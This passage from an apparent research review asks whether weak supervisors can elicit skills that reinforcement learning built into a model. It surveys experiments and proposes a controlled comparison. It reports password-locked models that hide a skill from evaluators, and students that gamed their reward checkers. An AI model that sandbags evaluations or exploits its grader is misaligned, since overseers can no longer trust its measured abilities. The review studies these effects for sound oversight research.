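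The published numbers give a rough PGR for AIME. The same base model scored 18.3% when trained with a stronger model's answers. With that score as the ceiling, the PGR is (17.5 − 7.2) / (18.3 − 7.2), or 93%, and the share of the student's own gain is (17.5 − 13.8) / (18.3 − 13.8), or 82%. The test has only 30 problems, though the scores appear to be averages over 32 attempts at each. The ceiling run didn't use true answers, and the two runs used different sets of synthetic problems. Some of the gain would also have come without the teacher, because continued training on the original, correctly labeled problems reached 14.5%.

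Filtering removed most of the teacher's errors before they could affect the reward. Liang, Li and colleagues kept a problem only if at least half of the teacher's answers agreed and the student gave the same answer in at least a quarter of its own attempts. On MATH500, these rules kept 407 of the 500 problems and raised the accuracy of the teacher's labels from 80.6% to 97.5%. Like the agreement filter used for imitation, this filter works only on problems the student can already solve fairly often. The student had been trained with reinforcement learning, but its skill was school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well.

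Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with a real model as the source of reward, in which Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained a student on programming tasks. Random errors affecting up to 15% of the groups of attempts lowered the student's score by less than 2 points. The best reward was 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model judged the programs and 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model did. Calculating a PGR would also require the small judge's own score on the programming tasks. Even so, the contrast suggests that a weak model's errors can do more damage than random noise.

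| Study | Source of the unreliable reward | Is the supervisor weaker than the student? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Student's common wrong answers, votes or confidence | No separate supervisor | Not calculable |
| Shao and colleagues | Random rewards | No separate supervisor | 74% of student's own gain |
| Lv and colleagues | Randomly flipped rewards | No separate supervisor | 95% of student's own gain |
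| Zhu and Kang | A model's own wrong answers | No separate supervisor | 9.0 points below correct labels on MATH500 |
| Liang, Li and colleagues | Filtered answers from another model | Only in geometry and on AIME 2024 | PGR of about 93% on AIME 2024 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Judgments by a small model | Weaker than the comparison judge | Not calculable |

A model's errors can do more damage partly because the student can learn to cause them. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the student's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another student, with a language model as its judge, learned to write little more than "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to approve. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) try to make judges of biological reasoning steps more reliable by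 training them on weak labels that several labelers agree on.

A judge's errors also change as the student improves. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge with no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the judge accepted 83% of wrong answers at both levels of difficulty, J would be 0.16 on the easiest problems and −0.32 on the hardest, where the reward would favor wrong answers over right ones. A strong student is most likely to surpass its supervisor on these hardest problems, which are also the most likely to require a skill that the base model lacked.

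## Is a skill learned by reinforcement learning harder to draw out once the model has it?

In most experiments so far, the student was still improving at the task when it received weak solutions or labels. A highly capable student can already do the task, so more labels for that task add little. If a model solves 90% of a set of programming problems and training on correct labels would raise that to only 91%, the supervisor's errors could easily outweigh the one-point gain.

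The supervisor instead has to direct the skill to a new use. A model that writes long programs may have learned a lot about what makes programs fail. Reinforcement learning rewarded it only for working code, but the supervisor wants it to judge whether another program does what the user asked, or to answer questions about its own plans. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 programs as sound or faulty, gets 30% of the labels wrong, and fine-tunes the model on them. Recovery is high if the model's judgments then match the actual faults rather than the supervisor's mistaken labels.

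### Why recovery might be lower or higher

Human text contains graded homework, code reviews and annotated chess games, so a pretrained model has seen people judge solutions as well as produce them. The leakage caveat therefore applies to judging too. For a skill beyond the human level, the model would have seen neither, so the labels might have to define the task rather than point to one the model already knows.

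People might also lack the concepts that the skill depends on. Suppose a supervisor grades chess plans and overrates those that win material. Two rules would fit most of the labels: "this plan improves the chance of winning" and "a decent player would like this plan". The second rule also fits the supervisor's mistakes, and a model that has read many human assessments of chess positions probably represents it well. Training on the labels could therefore teach the model to predict human opinion instead of using its better knowledge of chess.

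Reinforcement learning may also lower recovery by tying a skill to one output format. A model rewarded for answers at the end of long chains of reasoning may be able to use its skill only while writing such a chain. If the supervisor asks for a one-word verdict, the model may not use the skill at all.

On the other hand, a model uses a skill learned by reinforcement learning by default, so nobody has to find a prompt that draws it out. The model could judge an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. If it solves 90% of the problems, it would accept about 90% of correct answers and reject almost all wrong ones, except where it makes the same mistake. This method works for problems with one short answer, but not for programs, proofs or plans, because two good ones can differ greatly.

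Reinforcement learning also makes a skill more reliable, which could make it easier to draw out with weak labels. Suppose a supervisor's verdicts are right 70% of the time and the student's internal verdicts are right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two agree 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%, of the time. If the student's verdicts are right only 60% of the time, agreement falls to 54%, which is hard to tell from chance with few labels. But this argument assumes that a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at judging answers internally.

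### Does training to solve also improve judging?

Checking often seems easier than solving. People recognize facts they could not recall, and computer scientists study problems whose solutions appear much easier to check than to find. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects both ideas to language models and notes that much work on self-correction assumes models check better than they generate. It also cites measurements by Song and colleagues in which models seemed better at generating answers than at checking them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only solutions might widen such a gap.

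Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and another to judge its own solutions, rewarding correct verdicts. Both copies trained on the same problem set for 1,000 steps. The trained models and the originals then judged solutions written by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

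| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve hardly changed the smallest model's judging and made the middle one's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in judging, but their largest model fits this conclusion poorly. Training to solve raised its judging score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for training to judge, so it got 87% of the benefit without any practice in judging. One model of each size isn't enough to establish that the gap between the two kinds of training closes with scale, but the table doesn't support a general rule that judging fails to improve along with solving.

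The smallest model began below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. It may often have failed to give a usable verdict or favored one verdict over the other. Its training to judge used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which would help reduce such a bias. Some of its gain of almost 17 points may therefore not come from a better understanding of mathematics.

In the other direction, models trained to judge became about as good at solving as models trained to solve. The models trained to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, from smallest to largest, and those trained to solve averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest model also wrote solutions about a quarter as long after training to judge. Judging and solving therefore seem to draw on some of the same abilities, although they don't always improve together.

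The table records how well the models judge when asked, which is their starting score for the new use. A low starting score doesn't show how many labels a model would need to do better. Training the models to judge used up to 128,000 solutions (1,000 batches of 128) with verdicts from an answer key, which is too many to tell whether the training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. Most of Qwen's mathematical skill also comes from pretraining, so the experiment concerns a skill that reinforcement learning strengthened, but a skill built by reinforcement learning could behave differently.

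### How few examples can restore a hidden skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether fine-tuning would reveal a skill that a model was hiding from its evaluators, using models they knew had the skill. For most tasks, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do the task well. They then trained a model to imitate these strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the answers of a much weaker model, usually a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, when it didn't. The researchers then tried to restore the model's performance without using the password, taking its performance with the password as the ceiling.

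On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, restoring it took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution carries more information than the single letter that answers an MMLU question, and is harder to memorize. A verdict of "sound" or "faulty" is more like the single letter, so supervisors who want to draw out a model's ability to judge may need many more labels than the results with full solutions suggest.

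Weak demonstrations also helped, but less. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B became more accurate than Llama-7B but often remained far below their own ceiling. They could still make up the difference when given the password, so they had the skill despite the shortfall. Low recovery of a skill learned by reinforcement learning could likewise come from poor labels.

In one of the tasks, the skill is closer to one learned by RL. GPT-4 introduced errors into working programs and explained them, and the model had to write its own explanation of each error. An explanation counted as correct if a text-comparison model rated it close enough to GPT-4's. The strong model learned the task through supervised fine-tuning, then repeated rounds of preference training that taught it to favor the better of two of its own attempts. Fine-tuning the locked model on the strong model's explanations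 brought it to the ceiling, but fine-tuning it on GPT-4's explanations never did, however many were used.

Greenblatt and colleagues think that the locked model could not fit GPT-4's explanations well, and that reinforcement learning had produced better explanations than imitating GPT-4 could. If so, good human demonstrations may be a poor way to elicit a skill that a model has developed in its own way, and labels on the model's own attempts might work better. However, the locked model in this experiment had learned the skill by imitating the strong model, which had learned it by reinforcement learning.

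The researchers also tried rewarding the locked model for correct answers, without any good demonstrations. This restored most of the hidden performance in programming and error explanation, as long as the model's visible answers were good enough that some attempts succeeded. In mathematics, the locked model imitated the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was so weak that the locked model rarely found good solutions to reinforce. A student that already uses its skill by default wouldn't have this difficulty when solving problems, but it could when putting the skill to a new use.

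Some of the variations test whether a skill is tied to one format. In one, a model learned to give strong answers to mathematics problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish, which also used a different notation for formulas. A few good Spanish examples restored correct answers in Spanish, although the model had seen no correct Spanish solutions during the locking stage. In another variation, each group of subjects in MMLU had its own password. Training on correct answers in one group still improved performance in the others, by an amount that depended on the subjects.

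These results weaken the argument from format, because the model could still use the skill when the language, notation or subject changed. But it was still solving the same kind of problem, and it had probably learned some Spanish in pretraining. Chen and colleagues' results with smaller models suggest that going from writing a proof to judging one is a larger change.

Fine-tuning may also hide a skill only superficially, which would make it unusually easy to restore. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with the password lock in place from the start. Restoring the skill in these networks took two to four times as many examples as in networks locked after training, but the total was still small.

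A remaining difference is what the researchers call salience, meaning how readily training finds the skill among the other things a model could do. They had trained their models specifically to produce the strong answers, which may have made those answers easier to find than a naturally hidden ability. In a model with an RL-built skill, solving is highly salient because the model does it by default, but judging may not be salient.

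### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

Password-locked models learn from answers that other models wrote, so experiments on them don't show whether human labels fit a skill that developed without human examples. AlphaZero provides a test, because DeepMind trained it to superhuman strength at chess by having it play itself, without any human games. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the likely result of a position, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations.

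Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first tested whether familiar human concepts are present in this network. They took positions labeled according to whether a concept applied, and looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal activations that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

for every activation *z*⁺ from a position with the concept and every activation *z*⁻ from one without it. Among such directions, they chose one that relied on few components of the activations. If the direction captures the concept, the inequality should also hold for new positions.

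In a late layer of the network, it held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of test positions, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. As few as ten labeled positions were often enough to find the concepts about pieces, and the results for strategic themes were similar. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme inside the network made AlphaZero choose the right move more often in puzzles on that theme, so the network was using at least some of this information.

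A skill can therefore develop without human examples and still contain many human concepts that a few labels can pick out. This is good evidence that such skills are not inherently impossible for humans to supervise. The pieces are an easy test because they are part of the network's input. The strategic themes are a better test, but the labels in both cases were correct, and weak labels might have picked out a different direction.

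Schut and colleagues then searched for concepts that people may not have. They chose positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and looked for directions in the network's activations that separated the line of play preferred by AlphaZero's search procedure from inferior ones. This required no human labels. To see whether there were signs of new concepts, they compared AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activations on the same number of positions from human games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The number of dimensions is only a rough measure of the number of concepts.

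To find out which candidate concepts were teachable, they used a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in the relevant positions. They trained it to match those moves on examples of one concept, then tested it on other examples of the same concept. Fifty passes through a small set of examples taught as much as 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training had. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many candidates were already familiar or applied to only a single position, so that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

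Finally, four grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzle counts in the table follow from the published percentages and the study's design.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
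| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, and all four improved. But the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied something else in between. The study suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. However, the stronger player supplies the answers, which is the reverse of weak supervision.

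The grandmasters' mistakes are more informative about weak supervision because they show what a human supervisor might mislabel. In one line of play, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, mainly because an earlier bishop move has provoked a pawn advance that leaves the opponent's king vulnerable. A supervisor who valued material too highly would have labeled this a blunder. In another puzzle, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. That grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in an earlier puzzle on the same concept, so some concepts are hard to apply even after study.

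Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect which features they notice in a chess position. Errors caused by such principles are consistent, so a student model can learn to reproduce them, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. If people lack suitable concepts, their labels may therefore mislead the student even when it represents the truth well.

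AlphaZero is also an unusually favorable case for judging, because its network was trained both to choose moves and, through a separate output, to estimate how good a position is. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Chen and colleagues used for language models, like others of its kind, doesn't train a separate network to estimate value. A language model may still learn to evaluate partial solutions in order to write good ones, but its training doesn't directly require it to.

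### Do the proofs need pretraining?

Two theory papers from 2026 describe what a student's representations must be like for weak labels to work. The bound by Yao and colleagues depends on a region of student directions around the true one. At a distance *D* from the true direction, the weak labels pull the student toward it with a strength of at least μ*D*², while the supervisor's bias pushes the student away with a strength of at most φ*D*. The pull is therefore guaranteed to be stronger when *D* is greater than φ/μ. If φ/μ is 0.2, a student that starts at a distance of 0.8 will tend to move closer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee progress within a distance of 0.2.

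This result holds for any student in the region, however it got there. The proof uses pretraining only to supply a starting direction whose overlap with the truth is at least τ. If reinforcement learning supplied an equally good starting direction, the same inequality would apply.

The theorem assumes a good start, small enough updates, and a supervisor whose bias is small compared with the pull of the truth. For τ = 0.5, φ can be at most half of μ. For three common types of network function, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, although students in the paper's simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. A random start in many dimensions is almost 90 degrees away. The theorem doesn't determine how far from the truth a student would start on a judging task after reinforcement learning on solving.

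Awano and Suzuki assume that the student has less precise information, which identifies a smaller space containing the direction that matters for a task but not the direction itself. In their simulation, the full space had 1,024 dimensions and the smaller one had 128. A random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with the right one if it is drawn from the full space, and about 0.09 if it is drawn from the smaller space. The student also generates its own training inputs, almost all of them within the smaller space, and the weak model labels them.

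With this head start, the number of examples the student needs grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), where *s* is the size of the smaller space, and doesn't depend on the size of the full space. In the simulation, suitable neurons reached an overlap of about 0.95 with the direction for the labeled task, while neurons for another task kept their overlap with that task's direction. Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining provides the smaller space and don't derive this from training on text. Reinforcement learning could provide it equally well, as long as the space contains the direction for the new use. The theorem doesn't cover cases where judging depends on features that solving never required.

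Their result is also less relevant to PGR than its title suggests. The weak model must already be close to the right direction, and its remaining error limits how close the student is guaranteed to get. The student surpasses the weak model in that it learns the weak model's specialty and keeps abilities the weak model never had. The proof does not show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the labeled task, which a positive PGR requires.

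In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) treat weak supervision as transferring a concept from a weak model to a strong one that already has relevant latent knowledge. They prove that plain fine-tuning on the weak model's output has fundamental limits, and that a refinement-based method can overcome them. Poor recovery of a skill after plain fine-tuning could therefore be due to the method, even if the strong model's knowledge is adequate.

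The theory supports the optimistic reading only if the student has a suitable representation. Recovery then doesn't depend on where the representation came from, but none of the proofs shows that outcome-based reinforcement learning produces one that is suitable for uses it never rewarded.

### Weak labels for students that reinforcement learning has already trained

The most direct test would take a student that learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning and train it on weak labels to judge solutions. The closest published experiment appears to be the weak-teacher experiment in *SwS* by Liang and colleagues, where the student had already gone through a round of reinforcement learning. But that student was still solving mathematics problems in the same format, so it did not have to put its skill to a new use.

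The experiment gives some support to the argument that a skill is easier to recover if the model uses it by default. The student's own answers helped to filter the teacher's labels, and a stronger solver makes a better filter. For judging, a developer could similarly discard verdicts that conflict with the student's own solution, at least for problems with a single answer.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) take filtering further by scoring how far to trust each weak label and training only on the labels that pass. In several areas, including strategy games, their students matched and sometimes surpassed students trained on the reference labels. Using a trained student as the next teacher increased the gains. In some cases, the retained weak labels were better than the reference labels. The results from games suggest that weak supervision can work well outside ordinary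 language tasks, but they would be evidence about skills learned by reinforcement learning only if the students had learned to play from rewards.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the filter's tendency to keep easier examples first. When a skill is beyond the supervisor's level, the supervisor is probably reliable only on the easier examples, so the student would have to generalize from them to harder ones. Password-locked models generalized across difficulty in mathematics, where training on problems of one difficulty restored performance at the others. However, those models were trained on correct demonstrations, and they were recovering the ability to solve problems rather than learning to judge solutions.

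## How could recovery on the two kinds of skill be compared fairly?

No published study appears to have compared recovery from weak labels on a pretrained skill and an RL-built skill while keeping the rest of the experiment the same. The design in this section is therefore a proposal, although most of its parts come from published experiments. A fair comparison is difficult mainly because two skills with different origins usually differ in other ways, such as how hard they are, what mistakes a supervisor makes on them, and how well the student does before training on weak labels.

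### Three measurements that share a name

"Weak-to-strong" experiments measure at least three things, which differ in what the weak model supplies and in what the student can already do.

| What the weak model supplies | Student before weak training | Ceiling | What high recovery shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to imitate | Usually a base model | The student after reinforcement learning with correct rewards | Weak solutions can replace reinforcement learning |
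| Rewards for the student's own attempts | A model still learning the task | The student after reinforcement learning with correct rewards | Reinforcement learning tolerates the supervisor's mistakes |
| Labels for a new use of a skill | A model that already has the skill | The same model after training on correct labels for the new use | Weak labels can direct an existing skill |

Yuan and colleagues measured how far solutions can replace reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues studied unreliable rewards, though without a separate supervisor. In both studies the student was still improving at the task during weak training, so a low score could mean either that it failed to learn the skill or that it learned the skill and then failed to use it.

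The last measurement comes closest to supervising a model more capable than people. Developers can build a skill with tests, game results or known answers, without a person judging the work. They need people's judgment for questions that no program can check. By then the model may be better at the task than the people who label its work, so their labels have to direct a skill the model already has rather than teach it.

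Weak rewards still matter for skills that nobody can check at any stage, because the supervisor's mistakes then affect the learning itself. But an experiment that used weak rewards to build a skill and weak labels to direct it couldn't separate their effects. The proposal therefore uses correct rewards to build the skill and weak labels only afterward.

### The procedure in order

The experimenter first chooses two families of problems that are as similar as possible except in how often they appear in pretraining data. One family could be chains of ordinary arithmetic, and the other chains of the same length in an invented notation, like the letter-wheel system that Wang and colleagues used. Both need a program that generates problems and checks answers. *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides a collection of such programs, and Rahman and colleagues took their graph tasks from it.

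Each skill also needs a new use, which in this example is judging whether a worked solution to a problem is correct. A program inserts one wrong step into half the solutions, so the student would get 50% by guessing. The program must insert errors in the same way for both families. The experimenter must also decide whether the student may reason in writing before answering, and apply the same rule to both families.

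The next step is to test the base model. It should solve the arithmetic chains at a measurable rate. On the invented chains, it should fail in all of at least 1,024 fresh samples per problem under its best prompts, which is the standard proposed earlier for a skill built by RL. It should also be asked to judge some solutions from both families, since a model may recognize a correct solution it cannot write.

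The model would then learn the invented notation by reinforcement learning. Because a model that never succeeds gets no reward, training would start with single operations and move on to longer chains as the model improved. Training would reward only final answers, include no practice in judging, and end when the model solved chains in the invented notation about as often as ordinary ones.

The experimenter builds a weak supervisor for each family by fine-tuning a smaller model on correct verdicts, then has it label solutions it hasn't seen. Burns and colleagues used 50,000 chess puzzles to train the supervisors, another 50,000 for them to label, and 5,000 for the final test, and the same three-way split would work here. The small model will probably need more examples for the invented notation, which it has never encountered, than for arithmetic.

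Separate copies of the strong model then train on the weak labels for each family. Both copies need the same training settings and the same rule for when to stop, and the rule can't depend on true answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping when the student scored best against the true answers gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than a rule based on the weak labels. A stopping rule that happened to suit one kind of skill better could produce a false difference of that size.

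To measure the ceiling, the experimenter trains other copies of the strong model on the same solutions with correct verdicts. If the student receives any extra training, the ceiling model must receive it too. Burns and colleagues did this in reward modeling, giving both models additional training on the text of the answers. The experimenter can then calculate the PGR for each family and compare them.

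### Three ways to vary where a skill comes from

The procedure above compares two skills in one model, so the model's size, architecture and training history are the same for both. The student is also the kind of language model that developers supervise in practice. But letter wheels and arithmetic differ in more than how the model learned them. For instance, the invented notation might break into awkward tokens, or a single wrong step might be harder to spot in it. Either of these could explain a lower PGR on letter wheels.

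Swapping the roles of two tasks would solve much of this problem. The experimenter would invent two notations, A and B, and make two copies of a base model. The first copy would continue pretraining on text full of worked examples in A, then learn B by reinforcement learning. The second would do the reverse. If B is harder to judge, it lowers the result for the RL-built skill in the first copy and for the pretrained skill in the second, so averaging over the two copies cancels the effect. A program would generate the worked examples, so they would only imitate what human text provides, but the experimenter could control exactly what the model had read.

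The two kinds of skill can be compared on a single task, chess, because a network can learn it from records of human play or from self-play. AlphaZero used one architecture to learn chess, Go and shogi from scratch, although *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A chess network trained on human games and one trained by self-play could both then be trained on the same weak labels for the same positions. The supervisor's accuracy, its mistakes and the number of labels would be identical for both networks, which is impossible when comparing two different skills.

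Making the two networks equally good is harder. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts how AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, beat the earlier AlphaGo, which had also learned from human games, by 100 games to 0. An experimenter would have to use an early version of the self-play network, from before it overtook the network trained on human games. Expert moves also can't serve as the correct answers. The same book explains that a self-play network predicts the move it evaluates as best, which may be better than the expert's. Scoring the network against expert moves would count those better moves as mistakes.

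Testing on solved endgames would avoid this. Endgame tablebases list the result under perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, so a program can use them to check whether a position has exactly one winning move. Neither network would have been trained to answer that question, so it would be a new use of the skill. But *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) warns that strong play is not perfect play, and cites work by Trudeau and Bowling suggesting that self-play from the opening position gives weaker training on positions deep in the game. Two networks that win equally often could therefore differ in endgame skill, so the experimenter should match them on the kind of positions used in the test. Even then, the result might not hold for language models, since both networks only read chess boards.

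The remaining design measures recovery repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Its nearest precedent is the study by Yao and colleagues, who froze hundreds of pretraining checkpoints and trained only a linear output layer on each, using weak labels. They made one pass through the data and averaged the results over five random seeds. An experimenter could do the same with checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning, using the same labels each time. This would show whether recovery changes gradually, suddenly or not at all as the model learns the invented notation.

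The model's ability rises during training, however, and so does the ceiling. Early on, the ceiling may be too close to the supervisor's score for the PGR to be reliable. A better comparison would match checkpoints by their ceilings. For example, it could pair a reinforcement learning checkpoint with a ceiling of 80% on the invented notation and a pretraining checkpoint with a ceiling of 80% on arithmetic. Scores in Yao and colleagues' results kept fluctuating at late checkpoints, so each point in the comparison should average several neighboring checkpoints.

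For language models, the most informative experiment is probably to swap the roles of two notations and measure recovery at several checkpoints. Chess would be a useful second experiment because it removes the differences between tasks that the first experiment can only average out.

### Training on one skill changes others

Reinforcement learning on the invented notation would probably change the model's arithmetic too, which makes it harder to compare the two skills in one model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

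| Subject of training | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic only slightly. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining included a lot of mathematics but few logic problems or puzzles, so almost any reinforcement learning could activate the model's mathematical ability. They did not check this against the pretraining data.

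Better formatting may again explain part of the transfer, since the copies began at 8% to 11% on GPQA, the science test, where guessing would give 25%. The copy trained on mathematics scored 19.6% afterward, still below the rate for guessing.

Other experiments show a similar asymmetry. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, programming and science benefited from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables benefited little. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. In *REASONING GYM*, training on games raised algebra performance by 21.8% even though the models improved little at the games.

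These results complicate the comparison because reinforcement learning would also have improved the "pretrained" skill in the final model. Harder problems might reduce this effect. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* found that, after training on other subjects, scores on AIME 2024 and the LiveCodeBench programming test rose much less than scores on easier tests. Long arithmetic chains might therefore be a better choice than short ones.

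Reinforcement learning can also damage a skill. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained some copies on two subjects, one after the other. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Mathematics and logic interfered less with each other. Training on mathematics after logic lowered the logic score by 2.1 points, and training on logic after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 0.6 points.

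*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a single subject can lower performance on others. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems raised its mathematics average by 3.1 points but lowered its average on programming and knowledge tests by 1.8. When they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the mathematics average rose by 6.5 points and the other average by 1.4. In their main mathematics run, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains outside it widened with further training and then leveled off.

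The difference in starting models may explain much of the contrast with Yang, Wang and colleagues' results. A base model still has to learn general habits that help in every subject, such as reasoning in steps and finishing with an answer. The model that Hu and colleagues used already had these habits, so more of its further training was probably specific to mathematics. For the same reason, transfer in the proposed experiment could be positive early in reinforcement learning and negative later.

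The experimenter should measure both skills before and after reinforcement learning, and choose pairs of tasks where training on one has little effect on the other. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) finds that transfer varies sharply with the subject of training, and proposes a way to estimate it from the gradients, the directions in which training on each subject would change the model's weights. The experimenter could use such an estimate to rule out unsuitable pairs before the compute-intensive training begins.

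### What has to be equal

Recovery depends heavily on the supervisor, as it did on chess puzzles, so a gap in recovery could arise just because the arithmetic supervisor was more accurate than the letter-wheel supervisor. The experimenter can adjust how many correct examples each small model trains on until both reach, say, 60% accuracy. Their accuracy should also match at each chain length, since two supervisors can both average 60% while one fails mainly on long chains and the other fails about equally often at every length.

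The two skills should have similar ceilings, because PGR depends on the ceiling. With a supervisor at 60%, a student that reaches 68% has a PGR of 80% if the ceiling is 70% but only 40% if the ceiling is 80%. Making the problems longer or shorter can bring the ceilings closer together. Because the ceiling here measures judging, the experimenter should also check that the model solves problems in the two families about equally often. Otherwise, one skill may be less developed than the other.

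A fair comparison needs weak labels with similar kinds of error as well as equal accuracy. Burns and colleagues showed why in a small experiment with science questions, in which they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a medium-sized model. The supervisors saw only some of the features in these activations (as few as 10). The student saw all of them, so it could reproduce every mistake its supervisor made, and it did little better than its supervisor. The team then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random. These errors followed no pattern that the student could learn, and the student was far more accurate than its labels.

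If letter-wheel supervisors made more predictable mistakes than arithmetic supervisors, recovery on the letter-wheel skill would be lower for that reason alone. The experimenter could train a separate model to predict where each supervisor goes wrong, and adjust the supervisors until their mistakes are about equally predictable. A second set of students could train on randomly flipped labels that are as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Comparing the two sets of students would show how much of any gap between the skills depends on the pattern of the supervisors' errors.

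More labels give the student more chances to learn the task from scratch, but also more chances to learn the supervisor's mistakes. These effects could balance differently for the two skills. A comparison at 10,000 labels might find no gap between arithmetic and judging letter wheels because the labels had taught the student to judge letter wheels, even though 100 labels would have been enough for arithmetic. The experimenter should compare the skills at the same number of labels, and repeat the comparison at several sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

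Ideally, the student would have the same score on both skills before weak training, but equal scores don't guarantee that it is equally prepared to improve on both. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), several models with similar scores on a task combining two skills were given the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 problems. The model that had first learned the two skills separately nearly doubled its score, while models that had trained directly on some of the combined problems barely improved.

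That experiment used correct rewards, not weak labels, but it shows that a test score does not always show what a model is ready to learn. A second check would be a linear probe trained with correct labels to separate sound solutions from faulty ones. In the study by Yao and colleagues, such a probe's accuracy predicted success with weak labels better than the model's loss on pretraining text did.

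For both skills, researchers should use the same weak labels to train a copy of the base model that never went through reinforcement learning. For letter wheels, this shows how much a model can learn from the labels alone. Suppose the base model reaches 61% and the model with the RL-built skill reaches 68%. About seven points then depend on reinforcement learning. If the base model reached 67%, it would have learned nearly everything from the labels, and the result would be little evidence about directing an existing skill.

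Measuring this copy's recovery on arithmetic shows whether reinforcement learning changed how the model responds to weak labels in general. For example, training on long chains of reasoning might make a model worse at giving short verdicts on any subject. Recovery on arithmetic would then also be lower than in the base model, and low recovery on letter wheels couldn't be used as evidence about where that skill came from.

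### A comparison with invented numbers

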